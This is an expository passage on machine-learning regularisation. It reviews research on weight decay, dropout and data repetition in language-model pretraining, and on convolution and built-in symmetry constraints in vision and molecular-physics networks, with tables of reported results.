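Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the test loss of language models falls smoothly as the model or its training text grows. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) refined this into a formula known as the Chinchilla law, after one of their models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, write it as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

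where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to many small training runs. E is the loss that remains because the next word is never fully predictable. The second term is the cost of too small a model, and the third is the cost of too little text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34, doubling the parameters removes about 21 per cent of the second term.

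Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing, a larger model must be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model did better than an earlier 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same amount of computing, because they trained theirs on four times as much text.

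Neither term in the formula ever rises, so it has no peak. A peak would be surprising here, because these models are far from fitting their data exactly. By the usual count of examples times outputs, a model with 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million values to match for each parameter. The count is crude, as the experiment with random ImageNet labels showed, but the gap is so large that the conclusion should hold even if the count is well off. Extra text on a first pass also doesn't push a model towards its threshold, whereas using 4.5 times as many sentences did so for some of the translation models, which trained on the same sentences repeatedly.

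*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* also cites these language-model studies to argue that double descent is rare in practice, and again attributes this to the usual constraints. For single-pass pretraining, the lack of repeated examples seems enough to explain the rarity on its own.

The smooth law also depends on having enough text. Kaplan and colleagues saw the loss rise when they enlarged a model on a fixed data set, even with early stopping.

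### What weight decay does on a single pass

Developers use weight decay in single-pass training anyway, commonly at a strength of 0.1. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that it lowered the *training* loss by about 0.02, mostly in the last fifth of the run. If weight decay only limited how closely the model could fit its data, it would raise the training loss.

D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced the effect in their GPT-2 model, which they trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, and traced it to the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The optimisers that train language models move each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The same step therefore turns the weight vector further when the vector's length, ‖w‖, is smaller. A step of 0.1 at right angles to the vector turns a vector of length 10 by about 0.6 degrees and one of length 5 by about 1.1 degrees.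 Weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small, so it acts much like a higher learning rate. D'Angelo and colleagues call the ratio of the learning rate to ‖w‖ the effective learning rate.

To test this, they switched weight decay off and raised the learning rate during training so that the effective rate matched that of a run with weight decay. The two loss curves coincided from start to finish. A simple bound for least-squares regression suggests why a higher rate ends up helping. After t steps with learning rate η, the excess risk is at most about

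(1 − ημ)^t × (squared distance from the start to the best weights) + ησ²

where μ is the smallest curvature of the loss and σ² bounds the noise in the gradients. The first term is ground that training hasn't yet covered, and a higher rate shrinks it faster. The second is jitter, which a higher rate increases. The runs with weight decay had a higher loss for most of training, when jitter dominated, and a lower one at the end, when the schedule had brought the learning rate down.

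Weight decay also helped when weights were stored in bfloat16, a number format that saves time and memory by keeping 7 binary digits of the fraction instead of the usual 23. At a learning rate of 0.001, runs with weight decay were stable, while runs without it broke down late in training for all three random seeds. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the breakdown but slowed training.

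Both benefits come from mild weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues compared strengths of 0.1 and 1.0 in models trained for one pass over their text, and 1.0 gave a higher test loss at every compute budget.

For image classifiers trained with many passes over the data, D'Angelo and colleagues suggest another mechanism: weight decay stops the training loss from reaching zero, which preserves the random noise in the gradients, and this noise steers the network towards solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Small weights alone can't explain the benefit of weight decay, because networks that ended with the same training loss and ‖w‖ had different test errors if their earlier learning rates differed. The evidence for the mechanism is experimental, and they state the central claim as a conjecture.

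### Dropout on a single pass

Unlike weight decay, dropout does not also help optimisation. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) compares training without dropout to training with a dropout rate of 0.1 or 0.3, the share of units switched off at each step. It does this for two Pythia models, which predict the next token and have 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and for BERT, an older kind of model that fills in hidden words, which was trained on 10 billion tokens.

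The models without dropout had the lowest loss. They were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and at answering questions about a passage, and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training, which earlier work had recommended to reduce underfitting, was worse than using none. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3 but still made learning slower and less steady. Liu and colleagues plot the loss curves but do not report the size of the gap.

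Dropout trains a thinned-out network at each step, which slows learning. This can be worthwhile when the model will see the same examples again, but otherwise it has no benefit. Liu and colleagues turned dropout back on when they fine-tuned BERT on small labelled data sets, because that stage took two or three passes. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already suggested an untested schedule with no dropout on the first pass and a rate that rises with each later pass.

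### How much a repeated token is worth

The supply of text for pretraining is limited. Most languages have far less text than English, as do specialised subjects such as mathematics. Even for English, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by about 3 per cent each year, while the computing power developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold.

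The obvious remedy is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters to test this. They kept the number of processed tokens fixed and changed how many were unique. Their largest model had a validation loss (the loss on held-out text) only 0.5 per cent higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. Repeating the data continued to help up to about 16 passes.

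They summarised the results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text. With U unique tokens and R extra passes, the equivalent is

U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5, and no number is worth more than 16. The formula cannot describe a rising loss, but the loss did rise in some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, such as those with 44 passes. They expected that suitable regularisation could prevent this. They had left weight decay at 0.1 throughout.

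*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) gave a gloomier account of the same practice, in which models degrade over repeated passes. The degradation was worse for larger models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, reconcile the two findings with a single quantity:

z = (extra passes) × (parameters) / (unique tokens)

One study trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters without weight decay or dropout, and compared each run on repeated data with a run on the same amount of fresh text. It measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text. Repetition increased the loss by about 0.02 × z^1.07, where z is the number of passes after the first multiplied by the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. For a 300-million-parameter model that makes four passes over 500 million tokens, z is 1.8 and the extra loss is about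 0.038 bits per byte. With 5 billion tokens, this falls to about 0.003.

Muennighoff and colleagues' four-pass runs had z of about 0.6, where the predicted penalty is only 0.01. The runs in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* kept the text fixed while the models grew, so z grew too. Chai and Xiong tested both designs. On a fixed billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about four for one of 2 billion. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, it stayed near four for every model size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A larger model therefore needs fewer passes only if the amount of text stays the same.

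The harm from repeating data also depends on the kind of text. After 16 passes, a small model trained on computer code had a loss 0.16 bits per byte above its best, while the loss of a model of the same size trained on books had not risen. Code is more predictable than the text of books, and in Chai and Xiong's tests repetition did the most harm with the most predictable sources.

In one of their experiments, a constraint went from harmful to helpful as the data was repeated more. The constraint was a form of data augmentation that splits the same sentence into tokens in different ways, so that a repeated passage looks slightly different each time. The table shows how it changed the test loss of models with 45 million parameters.

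| Passes over the text | Change in loss from random splitting (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

In a single pass over the data, every sentence is already new to the model, so the variation that regularisation adds only makes the text harder to learn from. By 16 passes, it prevents most of the overfitting.

### Where strong weight decay starts to pay

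Lovelace and colleagues looked for the same turning point in weight decay. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their scaling law counts repeated tokens as new and adds a penalty for overfitting, P × z, to the Chinchilla formula. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent.

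Stronger weight decay also raises the single-pass loss, by an amount q. If q is roughly constant, the stronger setting gives a lower loss when the reduction it brings, 0.7Pz, exceeds q. This requires a large enough z, which means many passes, many parameters or little text. On a single pass, z = 0, so stronger weight decay only raises the loss, by q.

Lovelace and colleagues used their law to predict the best model size and number of passes for each setting, then trained those models. In the table, lower perplexity is better.

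| Unique tokens | Computing budget (operations) | Weight decay 0.1: size, passes | Perplexity | Weight decay 1.0: size, passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 350 million, 6 | 23.38 | 350 million, 6 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700 million, 5 | 22.91 | 550 million, 6 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 10¹⁹ | 3 billion, 2 | 23.13 | 1 billion, 6 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 5 | 18.52 | 830 million, 4 | 18.75 |
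| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 billion, 2 | 18.16 | 2.5 billion, 4 | 16.63 |

At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, strong weight decay was 2.8 points better with 250 million tokens but slightly worse with 500 million. A larger budget restored its advantage with 500 million tokens. With mild weight decay and 250 million tokens, more than tripling the budget hardly helped.

Near the turning point, which strength of weight decay works better can depend on the measure. In the first row, the model with strong weight decay has better perplexity, but the model with mild weight decay scores slightly better on a set of 19 language-understanding tasks (1.46 against 1.47, where lower is better).

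Making fewer passes over the data is a form of early stopping, so it also constrains the model. For a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations and 500 million tokens, the Chinchilla law, which treats every token as new, gives 700 million parameters and ten passes. Lovelace and colleagues' law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. With the same mild weight decay, the smaller model reached a perplexity of 20.44 and the larger one 17.73. Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised putting extra computation into passes more than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues borrowed from Hoffmann's runs, which fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass models poorly.

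Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that their law does not cover double descent. Its penalty only grows with repetition, so it would not predict a second fall in loss at very high repetition.

### Billions of parameters for 100 million tokens

Several groups have pushed this much further, by fixing a small corpus and assuming that computing power is unlimited. Kim and colleagues took 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, and with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then tuned weight decay as well, with these results:

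| Parameters | Parameters per unique token | Best number of passes | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 3 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings the loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards a limit of about 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The best loss with the usual weight decay was 3.75. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match their tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model. Nakkiran and colleagues had likewise found that tuning the penalty for each size removed the rise in error in linear regression and image classifiers. Reusing one setting did not work here either. When Kim and colleagues gave every model the weight decay of 0.8 that suited the smallest, the loss no longer fell steadily with size.

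A strength of 3.2 is 32 times the usual value, but short runs may account for part of the difference. Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no other updates would halve in about 6,900 steps at λ = 0.1 and in about 220 at λ = 3.2. The 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for only about 6,100 steps, with a learning rate that fell to zero, so the usual setting would have had little effect. Run length isn't the whole explanation, because when Kim and colleagues enlarged the text and the model together, the best strength stayed at about 0.8 even though the runs became longer.

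Strong weight decay also makes the loss fall slowly for most of the run and then drop quickly near the end, so anyone who compares settings halfway through will pick the wrong one. One flaw in the experiment is that the 1.4-billion-parameter model had fewer layers than the 600-million-parameter one, which may explain some of its poor results with mild weight decay.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found an even larger gain with 100 million tokens. For a model of 257 million parameters, strong, tuned weight decay cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42 and the perplexity from about 48 to 31. They then added a second constraint, which required the model at each step to also predict the next token from a copy of the text with a random share of the tokens hidden. This lowered the loss further at every model size, by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and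 0.03 at 1.4 billion. For corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that it helped as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text.

The effect on practical tasks was less clear. The largest reported gain, from 45 to 55 per cent on a set of yes-or-no questions, started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most of the other changes were small.

Xu and colleagues also show how a badly regularised baseline can mislead. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, did better than ordinary models on small corpora. Xu and colleagues saw the same advantage with weight decay at 0.1, where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay for both, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42 respectively, so the advantage came mostly from a lack of regularisation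 in the ordinary model. The losses aren't exactly comparable, because the diffusion model's figure is only an upper bound on its true loss.

The most extreme settings come from the NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest run by qlabs (2026) for the lowest validation loss after training on 100 million tokens. The baseline of February 2026 has 2.7 billion parameters, or 27 per token, which is 540 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. It uses a weight decay of 1.6 and a dropout rate of 0.1, and reached a loss of 3.402. Before the developers added heavy weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did better than the one with 2.7 billion. Adding dropout to weight decay then improved the loss further, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found on a single pass. The next entry shuffled the text before every pass and lowered the loss to 3.376. Entrants tune their methods against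 the same validation text, so the later records probably look a little better than they are.

### Averaging in place of a penalty

Kim and colleagues got a larger gain from training several models separately and averaging their outputs. A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57, and averaging eight of them reduced the loss to 3.32. Even an average of three had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Averaging reduced variance in the same way in the trees and classifiers of earlier sections.

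If averaging removes variance, each member should need less regularisation, and Kim and colleagues found this. The best members for a large group usually had half the weight decay of the best single model and twice as many passes over the data. Each member overfitted more, but in a different way from the others. The models have to be independent for averaging to work. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly as one system, it beat a single model by only 0.02.

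An average of many models takes a lot of compute to run, but a single model can be trained to keep the gain. Kim and colleagues used the group of eight to generate new text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36. In the post *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026), qlabs reports that ten 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens together matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

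### Testing the rule

These experiments suggest that mild weight decay helps training on a single pass over the data, while dropout, strong weight decay and random variation in the text raise the loss. They also suggest that strong regularisation becomes more useful as z increases, where z is the number of extra passes times the number of parameters per unique token.

Kim and colleagues found an exception when they continued pretraining Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeating the text raised the average score on three sets of mathematics problems from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent, but weight decay did not help. The model had 0.75 parameters per unique token, the same ratio as the 150-million-parameter model in the table above, which did best with a weight decay of 0.8.

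The difference is most likely due to the starting point. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. A new model starts with nothing learned, but Llama's weights already held what it had learned from a far larger body of text, and shrinking them erases some of it. A penalty on the distance from the original weights would avoid this. Averaging, which does not pull the weights towards any value, worked well. Eight models trained on the 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 per cent on average, compared with 39.2 for one model trained with the standard settings on a single pass over the full 73 billion tokens. z is therefore a guide to weight decay only for models trained from scratch.

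It is also unclear why strong weight decay works. D'Angelo and colleagues concluded that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, but the results on repeated text cast doubt on that claim, because weight decay helps just where models overfit. However, Kim and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay allowed a higher learning rate and more passes, so part of the gain could still come from better optimisation. Repeating D'Angelo and colleagues' test on a small corpus, with weight decay off and the effective learning rate matched, would show how much of the gain does.

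The boundary between one pass and many is less sharp than the rule implies. Web text contains many duplicates, and developers often repeat selected high-quality documents on purpose, so a model can train on some passages many times in what is nominally one pass. Chai and Xiong drew half of each model's training tokens from a subset that it saw eight times, with 20 training tokens per parameter. Compared with training on entirely fresh text, this raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters and by 0.022 at 1.2 billion. When the models saw the subset only twice, the loss rose by at most 0.004.

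Earlier studies cited by Chai and Xiong found that when developers repeat a small part of the text much more often than the rest, the damage peaks at an intermediate number of repeats. One of these studies went up to 20,000 repeats. The peak looks like double descent, with the number of repeats on the horizontal axis, and it can occur in a model that reads the rest of its text only once. Removing duplicates avoids the damage without a regularisation penalty that would slow the learning of everything else.

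## Convolution and rotational symmetry as built-in constraints when data are plentiful

Developers can reduce weight decay when text is plentiful, but a hard constraint still applies however large the data set is. How much this matters depends on whether the assumption behind the constraint is exactly or only approximately true.

### What a hard constraint saves and costs

Suppose the 500 features in the regression are readings from sensors in 100 groups of five. An engineer believes that the sensors in a group are interchangeable and makes them share one coefficient, which leaves 100 coefficients to estimate instead of 500. When examples far outnumber features, least squares has an excess risk of about σ²/n per coefficient, where σ² is the noise variance and n the number of examples. If the engineer is right, the constraint lowers the excess risk by about 400σ²/n.

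If the sensors in a group differ slightly, even the best shared coefficients miss the true ones. Write Δ² for the sum of the squared differences, an error that, unlike the bias from a fixed ridge penalty, does not fade as n grows. The constraint helps as long as 400σ²/n is larger than Δ², and the two are equal at

n = 400σ²/Δ²

With σ² = 0.25, as before, and Δ² = 0.01 (1 per cent of the signal), that is 10,000 examples. The table gives the exact excess risks.

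| Examples | No constraint | Shared coefficients, Δ² = 0 | Shared coefficients, Δ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2505 | 0.0278 | 0.0389 |
| 5,000 | 0.0278 | 0.0051 | 0.0153 |
| 10,000 | 0.0132 | 0.0025 | 0.0126 |
| 50,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |

The exact crossover is closer to 10,500 samples, because the rule ignores a few small terms. Quadrupling the noise variance would raise it to about 40,000. If the sensors really are interchangeable, the constrained model stays ahead at every sample size, although the gap becomes too small to matter as the sample grows.

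Nobody can calculate Δ² for a neural network, so researchers look for the crossover by training constrained and unconstrained networks on more and more data.

### Convolution and the size of the training set

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of its input and uses the same weights for every window. A fully connected layer that turns one 32 by 32 grid of numbers into another has about a million weights, while a convolution with 3 by 3 windows has nine. This reduction rests on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both are roughly true of photographs, which helps explain why Inception performs much better than a fully connected network on CIFAR-10.

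Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested an image model without most of this structure. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them much as a language model processes words. It can combine information from any of the patches from the first layer, and it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. It still keeps some built-in assumptions, since it applies the same weights to each patch.

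"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared transformers with convolutional ResNets on ImageNet after pretraining on 1.3 million, 14 million or 303 million labelled pictures. With 1.3 million pictures, the ResNets won, and a large transformer did worse than a smaller one even with tuned weight decay and dropout. With 14 million, the large and small transformers did about equally well. The transformers overtook the ResNets on the bigger data sets, but the larger transformers showed their full advantage only with 303 million pictures. After pretraining on that set, a large transformer reached 87.76 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, while the best ResNet reached 87.54 per cent and used about 15 times as much computing time.

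In a second experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed some of the differences between these data sets by training on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million pictures from the largest set, with the same settings throughout and no extra regularisation. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed similar computation on 9 million pictures, but better on 90 million or more. A larger pair showed the same reversal. Hybrids, which feed the output of a ResNet into a transformer, beat pure transformers when the amount of computation was small, but the difference vanished when it was large.

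The reversal looks like the sensor example, with a crossover between 9 and 90 million pictures. The crossover point depends on the quality of the labels as well as their number. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 20 per cent of the labels in the 303-million set are wrong, and that nobody had studied how label noise acts at this scale. By the linear formula, cleaner labels would make the crossover happen with fewer pictures.

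### Augmentation as a substitute for data

The subset experiment also left out the usual remedies for a small sample. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, trained vision transformers of several sizes with 28 combinations of augmentation, dropout, randomly skipped layers and weight decay. The augmentation randomly distorted pictures and blended pairs of them. They compared training on ImageNet with training on a set ten times larger, where 30 passes took about as much computing as 300 passes over ImageNet.

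| Pretraining pictures | Passes | Effect of augmentation and regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 300 | Every kind helps |
| 13 million | 30 | Every kind hurts, except in the largest models |
| 13 million | 300 | Augmentation helps more of the models but still hurts the smaller ones; dropout and skipped layers almost always hurt |

On the smaller set, the best combination helped about as much as ten times more data. On the larger set, with longer training, it produced models that matched or beat transformers trained on the 303 million pictures without that combination. Better training therefore met part of the apparent need for convolution or for hundreds of millions of pictures.

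The pattern in the table also appears with random splitting of text in language models, which helped only when training repeated the data often enough.

Augmentation has limits as a substitute for more data. A model trained with more augmentation needed about as much computation as one trained on more data. Models pretrained on the larger dataset also did clearly better on 19 other tasks, even when their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same. On a dataset of about 3,000 pet pictures, no amount of training from scratch brought a transformer close to the performance of one that started from pretrained weights.

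### Convolution since 2022

Convolutional networks caught up with transformers when researchers updated them. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) points out that earlier comparisons had not separated the type of network from the training procedure and many smaller design choices. Its ConvNeXt networks use only convolutions but adopt the transformers' design choices, and they compete well with transformers in accuracy and scalability. *CoAtNet* (2021) combines the two types of network and reached 90.88 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on three billion pictures, compared with 90.45 for the best pure transformer.

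In the largest test, *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks, on about four billion labelled images. The largest network reached 90.3 per cent on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google TPU chips. Published transformers had reached 90.2 and 90.3 per cent, and Smith and colleagues estimate that these would need 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours on the same hardware. The comparison is approximate because the transformers trained on a slightly smaller dataset and NFNets suit that particular chip.

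If convolution caused a sizeable fixed error, it should be visible with four billion images, and it isn't. The ResNets that levelled off in 2020 probably did so because of their older design and training recipe. However, Smith and colleagues' networks made at most eight passes over the data, so the computing budget may have limited both types of network before a small fixed error could matter.

Convolution is also a looser constraint than it appears. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how inconsistently a network treats shifted or rotated pictures. Even networks designed to be consistent fall short, largely because the operations between convolutions distort fine detail. Model size, data size and the training recipe can affect consistency more than the architecture does.

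*A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) reviews the literature and repeats the older conclusion that convolutional networks do better with limited data and transformers commonly do better with enough. In some recent tests of large pretrained networks on new tasks, however, convolutional networks scored higher. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) turns measurements over time into images, and reports 82.1 per cent for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and 81.6 per cent for a transformer. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) compares networks from the DINOv3 project at finding changes between satellite images. A ConvNeXt scored 0.8515 on overlap with the true changed area, and two transformers scored 0.8300 and 0.8330, although one was larger than the ConvNeXt and the other had been pretrained on satellite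 images.

These scores don't show which type of network learns more from abundant data. *Effects of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition* (2026) explains that the DINOv3 developers trained their ConvNeXts to imitate the project's main model. The constrained networks therefore inherited part of what that model had learned. The task-specific training sets are also much smaller than the pretraining sets, so a useful constraint helps more.

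### A constraint that is exactly true

Some assumptions from physics have Δ² = 0. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same, so the energy is invariant to rotation. The forces on its atoms rotate with it, so they are equivariant. Designers can build either property into a network.

In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) calculated how much a model gains from respecting a true symmetry. A molecule's true energy is the same in every orientation, so any variation in a model's predictions across rotated copies of the molecule is error. Replacing each prediction with the average over all rotated copies removes exactly this variation's contribution to the mean squared error. The averaged model therefore never does worse than the original, provided that every orientation is equally likely in the data.

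For linear regression with d independent, equal-variance features and more than d + 1 examples, they found that the average gain is

σ² × dim A / (n − d − 1)

where dim A is the number of independent directions in coefficient space that the symmetry rules out. If the sensors are truly interchangeable, dim A is 400, so the gain is 400σ²/(n − 501). This is the earlier estimate with an exact denominator. At 10,000 examples it removes 0.0105 of an excess risk of 0.0132. Near the interpolation threshold the gain is infinite, because the unconstrained error is.

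With fewer examples than features, using the symmetry also recovers signal that the minimum-norm solution misses. At n = 250 in the sensor example, averaging cuts the excess risk from 0.751 to 0.351, and about half of that reduction would remain without noise. Elesedy and Zaidi average the model after training. Building the constraint into the fit instead lowers the excess risk at n = 1,000 from 0.050 to 0.028.

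A rule can be true of a problem and still discard useful information in the training data. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a network that learns to draw samples from probability distributions, with a built-in rule that stretching the problem stretches the answer by the same factor. The rule helped on distributions unlike those in training. It reduced accuracy somewhat within the training families, probably because a network without it could learn their typical scale. On banana-shaped distributions, the measure of mismatch was 1.093 with the rule and 1.046 without it, though the network with the rule did better on another family.

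### Tests across data and computing budgets

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) asked whether a large enough data set or computing budget makes it unnecessary to build a true symmetry into a model. They compared a standard transformer with one that had symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts built in. Both were trained to predict how solid objects move and collide, using a simulator that could supply almost unlimited examples. Both also treated the parts of a scene as an unordered set and kept each object rigid, so even the standard transformer had some physics built in.

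They varied the amount of data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens, where a token is one small face of an object's surface, and kept the computing budget fixed. The symmetric network was more accurate throughout, with a much larger lead on small data sets. They then trained the standard transformer on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the scenes. After thousands of passes over a small data set, the transformer became as accurate as the symmetric network. With only a single pass, the copies made no difference.

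Augmentation made up for scarce data but not for scarce computing. With practically unlimited data, the symmetric network's loss was about half the standard network's at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. In the fitted scaling laws, loss is proportional to 1/C^0.236 for the symmetric network and 1/C^0.268 for the standard one, where C is the number of operations. These exponents are uncertain enough that they could be equal, so there is no real evidence that the curves cross, although extrapolating the fits would put a crossover at about 10²⁷ operations.

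The operation counts overstate the symmetric network's advantage, because it ran less efficiently on real hardware. Brehmer and colleagues report that training time could differ by as much as ten times between two models with the same operation count. By its scaling law, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computing to halve its loss, so a tenfold difference in speed would remove most of the symmetric network's advantage.

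### AlphaFold 3 and the cost of a true constraint

The best-known example of dropping a true symmetry is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them. AlphaFold 2 gave each amino acid its own frame of reference, which turned with the molecule. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced this with a diffusion module that removes noise directly from the atoms' coordinates. No part of the module enforces rotational symmetry, and it is instead trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures.

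Abramson and colleagues dropped built-in rotational symmetry from AlphaFold 3 for reasons that had little to do with the amount of data. Removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module had reduced its accuracy only modestly. Frames of reference designed for amino acids were also awkward for the drugs, ions and nucleic acids that the new model had to handle. AlphaFold 3 predicts protein complexes better than the earlier AlphaFold-Multimer, but so much else changed that the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the symmetry. Structures were not plentiful either. Some of the model's abilities began to decline during training, probably from overfitting, and the team used early stopping to choose the final version.

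The most obvious drawback of building in a true constraint is the extra computation. Brehmer and colleagues' symmetric network performs about ten times as many operations per parameter as a standard transformer. One alternative is to train an ordinary network with a penalty for inconsistent predictions on rotated inputs. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) reports that this approach matched or beat networks with the symmetry built in, and was up to 10 times faster at prediction and up to 2.5 times faster to train.

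A constraint can also make the right answer harder to find. Suppose a network has three inputs whose order doesn't matter and three hidden units with weights (a, b, b), (b, a, b) and (b, b, a). Each unit outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative, and the network adds the three outputs. Training adjusts only a and b. When a = b, the units are identical and receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Gradient descent in small steps can therefore reach the line a = b but never cross it.

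Suppose the correct weights are a = 1 and b = 0, and the inputs are independent normal variables with variance 1. If training starts with a below b, it cannot reach the correct weights. The best weights with a below b are near a = −0.32 and b = 0.66, with a mean squared error of about 0.05, compared with 2.45 for always predicting zero. More data would not help, because the network can express the right answer and the failure comes from its starting weights.

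Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, proved that barriers of this kind can create false minima in a broad class of symmetric networks. Relaxing the constraint gives training more routes, and in their experiments this sometimes let it reach the correct solution. That solution was still symmetric, but when the inputs swapped places, its hidden units did so in a different pattern from the one the original constraint had imposed. The constraint had therefore fixed the wrong internal arrangement, even though it correctly described the task's symmetry.

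The symmetry constraint can be relaxed for only part of training. In *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Chatzipantazis and colleagues (2024) add an unconstrained term to each layer and gradually shrink it, so that the finished network is exactly symmetric. This improved test performance for several existing architectures, though Xie and Smidt note that the improvements are often small.

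### The case for keeping the symmetry

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, argue that symmetry becomes more valuable with scale. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energies and forces of molecules, using up to 34 million examples from the public Open Molecules 2025 dataset. Each network made a single pass over the data. The loss fell as a power of the number of operations, with an exponent that depended on the network.

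| Network | Symmetry built in | Loss proportional to | Extra computing needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | No rotational symmetry | 1/C^0.142 | About 130 times |
| EGNN | Yes, using arrows that turn with the molecule | 1/C^0.173 | About 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Yes, using distances and angles | 1/C^0.255 | About 15 times |
| eSEN | Yes, using more detailed geometric features | 1/C^0.403 | About 6 times |

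In these figures, the gap widens as budgets grow, whereas Brehmer and colleagues found a constant ratio. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ordering when they measured training time on identical hardware, which answers part of the objection about compute.

They also tested the usual substitutes for built-in symmetry. With only 1 per cent of the data and 100 passes, the basic network overfitted and its power law broke down. Training on rotated copies restored the law, but the exponent was still about 0.14, so the gap with eSEN kept growing. A penalty for inconsistent predictions across five rotated copies of each molecule did not improve the exponent either. It also multiplied the computation by six, which they estimate shifted the whole curve and made the loss nearly 30 per cent higher at the same computing budget. Averaging predictions over rotations after training lowered the loss by a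 constant factor and soon stopped helping.

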